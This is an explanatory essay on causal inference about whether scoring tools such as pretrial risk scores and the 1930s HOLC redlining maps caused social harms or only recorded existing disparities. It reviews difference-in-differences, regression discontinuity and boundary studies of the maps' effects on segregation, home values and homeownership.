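# Telling whether an AI system caused a social harm or only recorded existing practice

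## What does it mean to say that a tool, and not the practice before it, caused a harm?

Courts, lenders, employers, police departments and child protection agencies use tools that grade or score people or places. Some are machine-learning models and others are paper checklists. One of the best known is a set of color-coded maps that a US federal agency drew in the 1930s. Unequal outcomes often follow the use of these tools. For example, a court adopts a risk score and then jails a larger share of one group than of another, or neighborhoods that a map-maker colored red are still poorer than adjacent ones eighty years later. Economists, statisticians, historians and lawyers have tried to work out how much of such an outcome the tool caused and how much would have happened anyway.

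People build these tools from past decisions, either by training a model on what judges or loan officers did or by asking local experts to grade neighborhoods as they already see them. If the past decisions were unequal, the grades will match that inequality on the day the tool goes into use, before anyone has acted on them. They will probably keep matching it afterwards, whether the tool changes a great deal or nothing. A close match between the grades and a later pattern of harm is therefore roughly what one should expect whether or not the tool caused the harm, so it does little to show which is true. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder name this as a key concern in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, since the maps may have "simply reflected and codified pre-existing differences" between neighborhoods.

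Codification here means that a tool records an existing pattern, whether or not it also changes anything. Amplification is the stronger claim that the pattern became larger, more lasting or more widespread than it would have been without the tool. Nobody can establish this by looking at the tool alone.

### The missing outcome

The usual definition of a causal effect comes from statistics. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) states it for a single unit, which may be a person, a household or a neighborhood. The causal effect of a treatment is Y<sub>t</sub> − Y<sub>c</sub>, where Y<sub>t</sub> is the outcome the unit would have with the treatment and Y<sub>c</sub> is the outcome the same unit would have without it. For a scoring tool, Y<sub>t</sub> is the outcome with the tool, and Y<sub>c</sub> is the counterfactual, or what would have happened to the same people or places had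 nobody used the tool.

Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and illustrates it with a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic program or the standard one. A teacher can test the child at the end of the year, but cannot find out how the same child would have scored after spending that year on the other program. Likewise, a judge who has read a defendant's score cannot go back and decide the case without having read it. Better record-keeping cannot supply the missing outcome, because it never happened.

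Holland's statistical solution is to estimate the average effect of a treatment instead of its effect on any one individual. If some units get the treatment and others do not, and the untreated units can stand in for the treated ones, then the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the average effect. Holland acknowledges that the assumptions behind using the untreated units this way are usually untestable.

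An average effect can also conceal opposite effects on different people. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and governance, gives the example of a treatment that raises an outcome by one for every man and lowers it by one for every woman. In a group that is half men and half women, the average effect is zero, though the treatment changed the outcome for everybody. Similarly, a risk score with a small average effect may have led judges to jail some people they would otherwise have released and to release others they would otherwise have jailed.

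### A county adopts a score

Take an invented county where judges decide whom to detain before trial. The county adopts a risk score. Similar counties nearby do not.

| Share of defendants detained | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The county, before the score | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| The county, after the score | 36% | 23% | 13 points |
| Similar counties, earlier period | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
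| Similar counties, later period | 33% | 21% | 12 points |

Detention was also rising in the other counties, where no judge had a risk score. If those counties are a fair guide, detention in this county would have reached 33% for group A and 21% for group B without the score. It actually reached 36% and 23%, so the score added 3 points for A and 2 for B. Of the final 13-point disparity (a difference in average outcomes between groups, whatever its cause), 10 points therefore predate the score, 2 come from a trend the county shared with its neighbors, and 1 is due to the score. Someone who looks only at the later period may blame the score for all 13 points, and someone who compares before with after will blame it for the 3 points by which the gap grew.

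That one point is only part of the harm. If police arrest 1,000 people from each group in the later period, judges detain 50 more people than they would have without the score, 30 from A and 20 from B. An observer who tracks only the gap misses most of these extra detentions.

The county's own figures are also compatible with a score that helped. Suppose detention in the similar counties had risen to 38% for A and 24% for B. Then the score would have lowered detention by 2 points for A and 1 point for B, and narrowed the gap by 1 point, even though detention rose and the gap widened in the county. EGAP illustrates this with cough medicine. People who take it cough more than people who don't, but the medicine presumably still works.

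The numbers in "10 plus 2 plus 1" add up because each is a step along one path from the old gap to the new one. They are not shares of blame because, as EGAP points out, the effects of different causes need not sum to 100%. Removing any one of several causes may be enough to prevent the same outcome. For example, it could be true both that 6 of the 10 older points would vanish if the county stopped holding people who cannot afford bail, and that 7 of the same 10 would vanish if its police changed whom they arrest.

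### Three ways to stand in for the missing outcome

The calculation above, the change where people used the tool minus the change where they did not, is called a difference-in-differences. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it "arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design". In a quasi-experimental design, researchers use a comparison that arose from events instead of creating one by experiment.

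Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool, average outcomes in the two places would have changed by the same amount (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*). The places can start at different levels. Counties that began at 25% for group A and ended at 28% would supply the same 3-point trend. But a rise from 25 to 28 is also a rise of 12%, and adding 12% to 30 gives 33.6 rather than 33, so it matters whether the trends are parallel in points or in percentages. The design also assumes that nobody responded to the tool before it arrived, which would be false if judges grew stricter during the training sessions a few months earlier. Finally, it assumes no spillover, meaning that the tool doesn't affect people or places outside the group that gets it. This assumption fails if judges in the next county hear about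 the score and start to copy its users.

Researchers cannot check the parallel trends assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened without the tool. They can look for a pre-trend, a difference that was already growing or shrinking before the tool arrived. They can also run a placebo test, which repeats the analysis where the tool cannot have had an effect, for instance by pretending that the county adopted its score two years early. Roth and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the search for pre-trends. Such tests often have low statistical power, so finding nothing may only mean that there was too little data, and going ahead only when the test finds no pre-trend introduces a distortion of its own.

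One remedy they describe is to assume that any departure from parallel trends after adoption was no larger than the largest one before it, and to report a range of effects. If the county had drifted from its neighbors by as much as one point in earlier years, both in group A's detention rate and in the gap, then the score's effect on group A lies between 2 and 4 points and its effect on the gap between 0 and 2. Under that assumption, the score still raised detention but may not have widened the disparity. A single county is also weak evidence, because the standard margins of error assume many places with the tool and many without.

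Regression discontinuity compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 100 and the software recommends detention from 70 up. Defendants who score 69 and 70 ought to be nearly alike except for the recommendation, whereas those who score 20 and 90 differ in many ways. If nothing else jumps at 70, the jump in detention there is the average effect of the recommendation for people at the cutoff. *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) derives this result formally. According to *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024), researchers usually defend the assumption that nothing else jumps by arguing that people cannot systematically and precisely control their scores. That argument fails if a clerk knows the cutoff and can change one answer on the form to turn a 70 into a 69.

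The estimate may not hold for defendants with scores far from 70. The jump at the cutoff measures the effect of a high grade compared with a slightly lower one. Defendants on both sides of the cutoff have scores and stand before judges who use them, so the jump doesn't measure the effect of the county's decision to start using scores.

A line on a map can serve as the cutoff. In *Boundary Discontinuity Designs*, Cattaneo, Titiunik and Yu (2025) trace the method back to studies such as Sandra Black's in 1999, which compared house prices on opposite sides of school attendance boundaries. Houses a short walk apart share a job market and a bus route, and Black reasoned that near the line they would be similar in everything except the school. Cattaneo and colleagues treat a more famous study, by David Card and Alan Krueger in 1994, as only a precursor. It compared fast-food restaurants in New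 Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage to $5.05, with restaurants in eastern Pennsylvania, but its sample extended to the New Jersey shore and it did not use distance to the border. Of the 82 published boundary studies that Cattaneo and colleagues collected, 76 reduced each location to its distance from the line and reported a single average for the whole boundary, which can hide a large effect on one stretch and none on another.

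*Geographic Difference-in-Discontinuities* (2021) lists two main threats to such comparisons. Other policies may change at the same line, and people may sort themselves across it. Risk maps add another problem, because a person grading neighborhoods has good reason to draw the line where the neighborhoods already differ.

In a randomized trial, researchers create the comparison themselves. They might show judges the score in half of the cases, picked by lottery, and withhold it in the rest. The lottery guarantees that each half represents the whole pool on average, which is enough for the difference between the halves to estimate the average effect. EGAP explains that the halves don't have to be identical.

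A trial still rests on assumptions. The lottery must run as planned, and there must be no spillover between the halves. Spillover is a real worry if a judge who has read several hundred scores starts to guess the missing ones, because that would make the halves more alike and the effect look smaller than it is. The trial also measures only the effect of showing scores to judges. If judges rarely look at the scores or rarely act on them, the estimated effect will be close to zero even for a badly skewed score. That estimate is correct for the score as the county uses it, but it would be a poor forecast for a county whose judges follow every recommendation.

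### What an audit leaves out

Most public argument about scoring tools rests on audits, which compare groups using the records of a tool in use. An auditor may count how often each group gets a high score, or how often people with high scores go on to do nothing wrong. These counts are useful, but they only describe what happened with the tool in place. The tool's causal effect is the difference between that and what would have happened without it.

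Suppose two counties have the same scores, error rates and 13-point gap in detention, but judges follow the score in the first county and file it unread in the second. Audits of the two counties would give the same results, although the tool has had no effect on detention in the second.

Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019) similarly argue in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, citing earlier work, that standard measures of fairness cannot be relied on to detect discrimination because they use only the observed pattern of predictions, outcomes, personal features and group membership. They propose instead estimating whether group membership has a causal effect on the decision, for example whether a woman's salary would have been different had she been a man with the same qualifications.

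Whether a person's race or gender affected a decision is a different causal question from whether adopting a tool caused harm, and it is harder to make sense of. Holland held that a student's schooling can cause a test result but the student's race or gender cannot, because a cause must be something the same person could have been exposed to or not. EGAP suggests asking instead about the effect of an employer's belief that an applicant is a man. Adopting a tool doesn't raise this problem, since a county that bought one could have declined to. The two questions can also have different answers, because a score that race did not affect could still lead judges to detain more people from every group.

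### Without the tool, but with what instead?

Holland insists that the effect of a cause "is always relative to another cause". "Without the tool" does not specify that other cause, and for scoring tools there are at least three candidates.

The obvious comparison is with existing practice, which can mean either how people made the same decisions before the tool or how they would make them now without it. The second is nearly always the better baseline, because practice might have changed even without the tool. In the invented county, the score raised detention in group A by 6 points compared with earlier practice, but by only 3 points compared with practice as it would have developed.

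Existing practice may include a cruder tool. Suppose that judges in the county, and in the similar counties, had long filled in a paper checklist for each defendant. Without the score, they would still have the checklist, so a second baseline is judges deciding with no grade of any kind. The third is the best alternative actually available. Perhaps the county could have released more people and sent them reminders of their court dates. The table compares invented detention rates for each option with the 36% and 23% that the county detained with the score.

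| Baseline | Group A | Group B | Effect of the score on A | Effect on B | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges keep the checklist | 33% | 21% | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| Judges use no scoring at all | 38% | 22% | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| County releases more people and sends reminders | 25% | 18% | +11 | +5 | +6 |

Depending on the baseline, the same score slightly widened the disparity, narrowed it, or widened it a lot, and none of these figures is an error. A county commissioner deciding whether to renew the contract should care most about the last row, while a defendant who says the new score made things worse than they were is talking about the first. Researchers tend to use existing practice as the baseline, at least partly because there are data on it, whereas perhaps nobody nearby has tried the best alternative.

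An outcome can therefore be no worse than before and still be harmful. If the score had left detention rates at exactly 33% and 21%, it would have had no effect relative to the checklist, but judges would still have been detaining 8 more people in every hundred from group A than the county needed to. There is also a separate argument that a tool can do harm by copying past decisions accurately.

A causal claim can be impossible to assess if its baseline is vague. EGAP's example is the claim that Wall Street caused the recession, which could mean compared with a world without Wall Street or with one in which certain bankers made different choices. The claim that redlining maps caused segregation is also too vague to assess until someone specifies which federal actions would be absent along with the maps.

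### The maps of the 1930s

Redlining means denying or restricting credit because of the neighborhood, often because of who lives there. According to *Redlining and the Homeowners' Loan Corporation* (Hillier, 2003), community groups in the Austin neighborhood of Chicago coined the word in the late 1960s, after the maps were made. It referred to the red lines that lenders and insurers admitted drawing around areas they would not serve.

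The dispute involves two federal agencies. During the Depression, roughly 40 percent of home borrowers fell behind on their payments, and in June 1933 the government set up the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) to buy troubled mortgages from lenders and refinance them on easier terms. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023) report in *The HOLC Maps* that by June 1936, when it stopped lending, the agency had refinanced over a million loans and held about a tenth of all non-farm mortgages in the country.

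In September 1935, after making about 90 percent of their loans, HOLC officials began the survey of city housing markets that produced the maps. They wanted to manage the agency's existing loans and sell its foreclosed houses. Over the next five years, staff consulted local real estate professionals and graded neighborhoods in more than 200 cities from A (green), the safest for lending, through B (blue) and C (yellow) to D (red), the riskiest. In Cleveland, 19 realtors helped prepare 189 area descriptions. The forms had entries for the "infiltration" of Black or foreign families. In the nine large cities that Fishback and colleagues studied, over 95 percent of Black homeowners lived in D zones, though 92 percent of all homeowners in those zones were white.

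Because of this timing, HOLC could hardly have used the maps to choose its own borrowers. If the maps changed who got credit, they did so through someone else who saw them, so one of the main disputes is whether others used the maps.

The main candidate is the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which Congress created in 1934. It insures mortgages from private lenders and makes no loans itself. Unlike HOLC, it was permanent from the start. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) describes how the law required the FHA to back only "economically sound" loans, and how its officials took this to rule out neighborhoods whose racial makeup might change. The FHA began large-scale insurance early in 1935, months before HOLC's mapping project, and produced its own neighborhood ratings. By 1940 it insured 13 percent of outstanding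 mortgage debt on homes for one to four families.

HOLC's rating maps survive, but almost none of the FHA's do. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) partly attributes the intense study of HOLC's maps to their careful preservation. Scholars may have credited the surviving maps with effects that the lost ones caused.

"Without the maps" could describe several worlds. In one, HOLC refinances its million loans but never grades neighborhoods, while the FHA carries on as it did. In another, neither agency grades neighborhoods. In a third, both lend or insure without regard to race, though Congress had encouraged neither to do so. The HOLC maps might have made little difference compared with the first world, even if federal housing policy did enormous damage compared with the third.

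The historian Kenneth Jackson found the HOLC maps in the National Archives and connected them with redlining, first in a 1980 article and then in his 1985 book *Crabgrass Frontier*. Hillier shows that Jackson's text supports two readings. The cautious reading is that HOLC "institutionalized, rather than initiated" redlining by giving federal endorsement to standards that realtors and lenders already applied. The bolder reading is that HOLC started redlining, and Jackson did write that a less favorable judgment of the agency would be that it "initiated the practice". Many later scholars adopted the bolder reading without testing it.

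The cautious reading can also carry an unacknowledged causal claim. NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021), a digest of an earlier version of the study by Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, reports that the maps did not create segregated neighborhoods but "locked in" patterns that already existed. Evidence that Black households were concentrated in distressed areas by 1930 supports the claim that the maps did not create the segregation. But locking in a pattern means making it last longer than it otherwise would, which is amplification, and a census taken before the maps cannot establish that.

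Researchers at the University of Richmond have since digitized the maps, and studies that overlay them on present-day conditions have multiplied. The urban historian Gioielli (2022) complains of a "redlining vampire", a cause from the 1930s that never ages or changes. One of Gioielli's examples is a study of 108 urban areas, which found that neighborhoods once colored red are generally hotter today and have fewer trees. But decades of highway building, urban renewal, deindustrialization and private lending decisions came after the maps, and the overlap alone cannot distinguish the maps' effects from what was already under way in those neighborhoods when HOLC's staff colored them in.

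## Did the lines on the redlining maps change the neighborhoods on either side?

HOLC's lines often followed major streets. Economists have compared the areas just on either side of them, as studies of school attendance boundaries do. They can attribute a later difference at the line to the grade only if nothing else already differed there.

Appel and Nickerson (2016), in *Pockets of Poverty*, traced 58 of the maps by hand and compared census blocks on either side of a line, within 250 to 1,000 meters of it. In 1990, homes on the worse-graded side were worth 4.3 to 4.8% less, or about $7,500 per home. The difference stayed at around 4% when they left out lines that followed rivers, railways or landmarks such as parks.

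That difference means little if homes on the worse-graded side were already cheaper in the 1930s. Appel and Nickerson checked block records from the 1940 census and found no jump in rents, vacancies, disrepair or racial makeup at the lines. But that census was taken after HOLC had made its maps. They also pooled every kind of line, including lines between A and B zones, where almost nobody on either side was Black. Averaging across all the lines could easily hide a jump at the C–D lines.

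Fishback and colleagues looked only at C–D lines, using the 1930 census and addresses in nine large northern cities. Moving from the C side to the D side, house prices dropped by 9% at the line and the Black share of households rose by 4.9 points, seven to ten years before HOLC finished its maps of those cities. Rents dropped by 1.6%, too little to distinguish from zero. This may partly explain why Appel and Nickerson found no jump in the 1940 block records, which listed rents but not house prices. The 9% drop in 1930 is about twice the 1990 difference that Appel and Nickerson attribute to the maps. The two figures come from different cities and different mixes of lines, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but the 1930 gap is large enough to matter.

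Homeownership has the same problem. For *The Impact of 1930s Maps of Mortgage Risk on Modern Home Ownership*, Cragun and Barnett (2025) located the 1940 census blocks of Birmingham, Alabama, by hand. They found that in 1940, households in a lower-graded block were about 10 percentage points less likely to own their home than nearby households in a block one grade higher. In 2010, the gaps across all mapped cities ranged from 2 to 13 points. They conclude that studies relying on recent gaps severely overstate the maps' effect.

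Birmingham is only one city, and perhaps an unusual one. In Aaronson and colleagues' much larger sample, the 1930 homeownership gap was between 4 and 5 points at both C–D and B–C lines. The 1940 census also came after the maps, though probably too soon for the grades to have produced a 10-point gap.

Cragun and Barnett also distrust the obvious remedy of subtracting the old gap from the new one. If housing became more unequal in general over the twentieth century, the gaps across these lines would have widened even if HOLC had never graded any neighborhoods.

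### Lines that HOLC could have drawn

Aaronson and colleagues faced the same difficulty and tried to correct the comparison. They drew a quarter-mile-wide strip on each side of every line in digitized maps of 149 cities, then followed the strips through census data from 1910 to 2010.

Comparing strips instead of whole neighborhoods removes much of the prior difference. In 1930, the Black share of the population was 13.5 percentage points higher in D zones than in C zones, but only about 6 points higher in the D strips than in the C strips across the line. The gap between the strips had been about 3 points in 1910, so it was already growing before the maps were drawn. A plain difference-in-differences across the lines would count any continuation of that growth as an effect of the maps.

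Aaronson and colleagues needed a set of lines with the same history but no change of grade. HOLC's zones were large, and a D zone might well contain a few streets that resembled a C zone but were too small to color separately. HOLC could have drawn lines around these pockets but didn't. To find such lines, the researchers laid a half-mile grid over each city and kept the pieces of the grid that did not overlap a real line. For the C–D analysis, they used only pieces with the same grade on both sides. They gave each piece its own pair of quarter-mile strips and chose at random which strip to call the "lower-graded" one.

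Most grid lines don't follow any real division between neighborhoods, so a plain average over them would make a poor comparison. Aaronson and colleagues therefore estimated a propensity score for every line, which is the probability that a line with its characteristics would be a real HOLC line. The characteristics were the differences between the two sides of the line in 1910, 1920 and 1930 in measures such as Black share, population density, homeownership, house values and rents, where the census recorded them. They then gave each grid line with score p a weight of p/(1 − p), so that lines resembling real HOLC lines counted more. A grid line with a score of 0.8 gets a weight of 4, sixteen times the 0.25 given to one with a score of 0.2.

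Weighting gave the comparison lines a history similar to that of the real C–D lines. The gap in Black share grew from 2.5 points in 1910 to 6.2 in 1930 at the real lines, and from 1.9 to 5.3 at the weighted comparison lines.

The estimate of the maps' effect is then a triple difference, which takes differences across each line, over time, and between the two kinds of line. If M is the gap at the map lines and K is the gap at the comparison lines, the effect in year t is

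(M<sub>t</sub> − M<sub>1930</sub>) − (K<sub>t</sub> − K<sub>1930</sub>).

This assumes that, without the maps, the gaps at the two kinds of line would have followed parallel trends. The table gives Aaronson and colleagues' estimates for Black share, in percentage points. The last column comes from their separate analysis of less predictable map lines, which is explained below.

| Year | Gap at C–D map lines | Gap at comparison lines | Triple difference | Gap at low-propensity map lines |
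|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 2.5 | 1.9 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1920 | 2.9 | 2.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1930 | 6.2 | 5.3 | baseline | 0.7 |
| 1940 | 7.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1950 | 10.1 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| 1960 | 9.4 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| 1970 | 11.3 | −0.7 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| 1980 | 8.7 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| 1990 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 2010 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

For 1970, the calculation is (11.3 − 6.2) − (−0.7 − 5.3) = 5.1 + 6.0 = 11.1 points. The standard error is 3.1 points, so the data are compatible with an effect of about 5 to 17 points.

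The estimate depends at least as much on the comparison lines, which HOLC never drew, as on the map lines. The gap at the map lines grew by 5.1 points, and the other 6.0 points of the estimate come from a gap that narrowed at the comparison lines. By 2010 the gap at the map lines was smaller than in 1930, and the estimated effect is above zero only because the gap at the comparison lines had fallen further.

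### Would the comparison gaps have closed anyway?

Aaronson and colleagues interpret the closing gaps as showing what happens to a divided area when nobody formally restricts credit on one side of it. Another possible explanation is regression to the mean. The weighting favors grid lines that had a large gap in 1930. Some of those gaps must have marked lasting divisions, but others will have reflected where a few families happened to live in the census year. If a strip has 20 recorded households and one of them is Black, the Black share is 5%. If that family moves a few streets away before the next census, a 5-point gap across an arbitrary line disappears without credit having played any part.

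HOLC's own lines were less exposed to such accidents. Local realtors used their years of experience with those streets to help place the lines where they thought neighborhoods differed, so a gap at a real line was more likely to last. The gaps at two sets of lines can therefore match almost perfectly up to 1930 and then diverge even if the maps had no effect.

The timing is at least compatible with regression to the mean. The gap at the comparison lines more than doubled between 1920 and 1930 and had nearly gone by 1950. But the data changed in 1950 from individual addresses to census tracts, which are much larger than the strips. Where one tract covers both sides of a line, both sides receive the same figures and the measured gap shrinks. Aaronson and colleagues reran the analysis with tracts in every year and still found gaps well above their earlier level from 1950 to 1980, so the change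 in data does not seem to have created the main result. This check doesn't show how much of the narrowing at the comparison lines was regression to the mean.

A better method does without the comparison lines. HOLC's staff had to close every shape they drew, so some edges probably ran along a convenient street several blocks from any real change in the neighborhood. Aaronson and colleagues call these lines idiosyncratic. To find them, the researchers took the half of the C–D map lines with the lowest propensity scores, meaning the lines HOLC was least likely to draw given the census data. This left 567 lines in 97 cities. The gap in Black share at these lines was below 1 percentage point in 1910, 1920 and 1930, rose to 9.1 points in 1970, and fell to 1.6 in 2010.

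There was almost no gap across these lines to start with, and the estimate doesn't use a comparison group whose gap could shrink. Nearly all of the 9.1-point gap opened after 1930. This is the most persuasive result in the boundary studies. It is close to the triple-difference estimate of 11.1 points, which suggests that regression to the mean is not the main source of the 11.1 points.

Still, choosing lines because they had a small gap in 1930 creates the opposite problem. Some will have had a small gap by chance. At others, the two sides may have started to differ in the five to ten years between the 1930 census and the arrival of HOLC's staff. Either way, the gap would tend to grow even if the map had no effect. The gap at these lines had already reached 2.0 points in 1940, when no map was more than five years old.

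A return to the average seems unlikely to explain the whole rise, since the average C–D line had a gap of only 6.2 points in 1930 and the gap at the low-propensity lines reached 9.1. But the Black share near C–D lines also grew over that period, from 2.4% to 31% on the C side and from 8.6% to 46% on the D side, so any real difference between neighborhoods could produce a larger gap in percentage points. The low-propensity lines are good evidence against the objection about shrinking gaps, but they leave some doubt about how much of the 9.1 points the maps caused.

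### House values, homeownership and the yellow zones

The housing results at C–D lines show a similar pattern. The gap in house values at the map lines was about 16% in 1930, widened to about 27% by 1980 and narrowed to under 3% by 2010. At the comparison lines, a gap of similar size had closed by 1950.

The homeownership result is less robust. The gap at the map lines was about 3 to 4 points before HOLC drew the maps, stayed near that level until 1980, and then fell to 1 or 2. The estimated effect therefore comes mostly from the gap closing at the comparison lines. The result is also statistically the weakest of the four C–D results. After Aaronson and colleagues adjust for testing four outcomes, chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Black share, house values and rents. However, using the low-propensity lines produces broadly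 the same result.

Lines between B and C zones offer a useful check, because hardly any Black families lived on either side of them in 1930. By 1950, a gap of about 4 percentage points in Black share had opened at these lines. It passed 8 points by 1970 and had fallen to about 2 by 2010. Regression to the mean at the comparison lines cannot explain this, because the comparison lines for this analysis started with no racial gap and stayed near zero throughout. The result is statistically weaker than the one for C–D lines, with a corrected probability of about 9% that chance would produce it.

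Aaronson and colleagues call the harm to C zones "yellow-lining", after their color on the maps. In some respects it lasted longer than the harm to D zones. In 2010, the C side still had a homeownership rate about 7 points lower than the B side, and houses there were worth about 7.5% less. For homeownership, the estimate from the low-propensity lines is half as large, at 3.5 points. One possible reason the harm lasted longer is that lenders already avoided the D zones, so a bad grade could change more in the C zones. Another is that the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which pushed banks to lend in low-income areas, helped D zones more than C zones. Aaronson and colleagues do not settle on either explanation.

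To estimate how much of the inequality between neighborhoods the maps would explain, Aaronson and colleagues divided the effects at the low-propensity lines by the gaps between entire zones. The gap in Black share at those lines averaged about 5 percentage points more from 1950 to 1980 than in 1930. The gap between whole D and C zones averaged about 22 points, so the maps would account for roughly a quarter of it. Their own estimates are 15 to 30% for both Black share and homeownership, and 40% for house values. Between C and B zones, they attribute about half of the gaps in homeownership and house values to the maps. After 1980, the shares attributed to the maps fall to between 0 and 20%.

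These percentages extrapolate an effect measured within a quarter of a mile of a line to places much deeper inside a zone. If a D grade led buyers and investors to choose the C side instead, the gap at the line includes the C side's gain as well as the D side's loss, so it overstates the harm to the D zone. The gap understates the harm if disinvestment was worse in the middle of a D zone than at its edge.

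Differences between neighborhoods on either side of the HOLC lines may also reflect grades given by another agency, the FHA. In Chicago, where an FHA map survives, the two agencies gave the same grade to areas holding about 82% of the population. Aaronson and colleagues accept that their estimates combine the effects of both agencies' lines wherever those lines coincide.

### Mapmakers as forecasters

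Fishback and colleagues raise a deeper objection to the comparison lines. Suppose two streets looked identical in the census, each with slightly poorer households on its south side. Local realtors knew that owners south of the first street were already trying to sell, while the second street was stable, so they drew a line along only the first. Forty years later, the gap has widened at the first street but not at the second, and this would have happened even if no one had used HOLC's map. Matching on census data cannot remove the problem, because the realtors knew things the census did not record.

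Some evidence suggests that the mapmakers knew their cities well. HOLC's forms asked for each neighborhood's expected trend in desirability over the next 10 to 15 years. Fishback and colleagues compared the answers with what happened between 1930 and 1940. House price growth was 46% higher in zones with an upward forecast than in zones with a downward one, and rent growth was 22% higher. The C–D lines also separated neighborhoods that were changing differently. Over the same decade, house values on the D side lost about another 5.5% relative to the C side, and the gap in Black share grew by 1.6 percentage points.

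But HOLC's consultants in these cities gave their forecasts between 1937 and 1940, when most of the decade was over and they could have already seen much of the change they were "predicting". The comparison shows that the consultants recognized recent change, but not that they could foresee 1970, when the estimated effect on Black share was largest. Their forecasts were not even reliably related to changes in Black share during the 1930s.

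However, the objection requires only that realtors noticed a process that was already under way and then continued for decades. They also sold these houses, and could have steered buyers according to their own expectations without consulting a map.

Fishback and colleagues also tested whether HOLC's staff had placed the lines more or less arbitrarily. They moved each C–D line at random to one of 101 positions within 250 meters of the true one, measured the jumps again, and repeated this 1,000 times. Fewer than 2% of the random maps produced a jump in house prices like the one at the real lines. The real lines were evidently placed with care, at least on average in these nine cities.

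This is compatible with Aaronson and colleagues' claim about idiosyncratic lines, which covers only the half of the lines that the census data predict least well. But it raises doubts about that half. A line with no visible justification in the 1930 census may have been drawn arbitrarily to close a shape, or it may reflect something a realtor knew, and the propensity score does not distinguish the two cases. So the forecasting objection applies to the low-propensity lines too. Aaronson and colleagues respond to it mainly by comparing cities just above and just below a population of 40,000, the threshold at which HOLC began to make maps.

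### Did race move the lines?

Fishback and colleagues also calculate that racial bias in how the maps were made can explain at most 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in D zones. People sometimes mistake this figure for an estimate of the maps' effect.

The calculation starts from where Black households lived relative to the C–D lines. Their share generally rose with distance into the D zone, with a bump of about 5 percentage points between 40 and 100 meters inside the line. HOLC's staff may have moved some lines outward to include Black households at the edge of a C area.

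To get an upper limit, Fishback and colleagues imagined moving every C–D line 100 meters into the D zone. This would remove about 20% of the Black households from their D-zone sample, but also 37% of the white households, so it is hardly a realistic picture of a map without bias. In a second calculation, they smoothed away only the bump and moved the excess Black households to the C side. That affects 2.8% of Black households and 2% of Black-owned homes, somewhat less than the 4% they give as the lower end of their range. In either case, most Black families lived too deep inside poor neighborhoods for small changes to the lines to affect them.

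The calculation treats each neighborhood's grade as fixed and tests only the position of its edges. To test the grades separately, Fishback and colleagues built an index of economic distress from census data other than race, such as rents, house values and occupations. Among areas with a D grade, those with a larger Black population were generally worse off on this index. If HOLC had marked down prosperous areas because Black people lived there, one would expect the opposite. The researchers infer that most of these neighborhoods would have received a D even if the mapmakers had not known the residents' race.

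That finding is about averages, and race did decide some grades. Aaronson and colleagues reproduce the form for one area of Tacoma, Washington, which states that it "might be classed as a 'low yellow' area" if not for its Black and foreign residents. Grades that match a low index can also still reflect discrimination. Fishback and colleagues themselves attribute the poverty of Black neighborhoods to decades of discrimination in jobs, schooling and housing.

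The 4 to 20% range concerns how the maps were drawn, while the boundary studies try to measure their effects, and the two can vary independently. Mapmakers with no racial bias could have harmed a neighborhood by accurately grading it as a poor risk, if lenders then refused to lend there. Even a map that put every Black household in a D zone out of malice would have changed nothing if no one had acted on it. The range therefore does not show that the maps caused at most a fifth of later segregation, or that the other four-fifths would have happened anyway.

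### Newer boundary studies

Recent statistical work has clarified what an average over many lines means. Cattaneo and colleagues show that the usual estimate, which pools everyone near a boundary, converges on

τ = ∫ τ(b) f(b) db / ∫ f(b) db,

where b is a point on the boundary, τ(b) is the average effect at that point, and f(b) is the density of observations there. Crowded stretches of the line therefore count for more than empty ones. In a study of the maps, the average runs over thousands of lines in many cities, and Aaronson and colleagues did find that the effects differed substantially between cities.

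Cattaneo and colleagues also warn against choosing the strip width that minimizes the estimate's expected error and then calculating an ordinary confidence interval, as researchers often do. The bias that remains at that width is too large for the interval to be valid, so researchers will report effects that are not there more often than they intend. They can instead fit a more flexible curve on each side of the line and correct for the bias. The size of the bias depends partly on the shape of the boundary, which is a particular concern with lines as jagged as HOLC's.

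The theory assumes that researchers know where each household or event is, but in many studies of the maps they know only its census block. None of these refinements helps if the neighborhoods already differed at the line before the maps were drawn.

*Historical Redlining and Disparities in Neighborhood Violence* (Mello and Cho, 2026) applies the boundary design to shootings between 2014 and 2023 in about 400,000 census blocks across 223 cities. Blocks on the better-graded side of a line were 2.5 percentage points, or about 20%, less likely to have had any gun violence over the period. With the more flexible method that corrects for bias, the difference is sometimes only about half as large. Because many blocks straddle a line, Mello and Cho leave out any block whose center is within 81 meters of one. They therefore estimate the jump at the line by extrapolating from blocks a little farther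 away.

They have no data on violence before the maps, so they cannot subtract any gap that already existed. They argue that the differences Aaronson and colleagues found for 1930 were differences between strips, not sudden jumps at the lines. This is hard to accept, because Fishback and colleagues measured jumps at the lines in 1930, and Aaronson and colleagues report meaningful differences even between households a single city block from the line.

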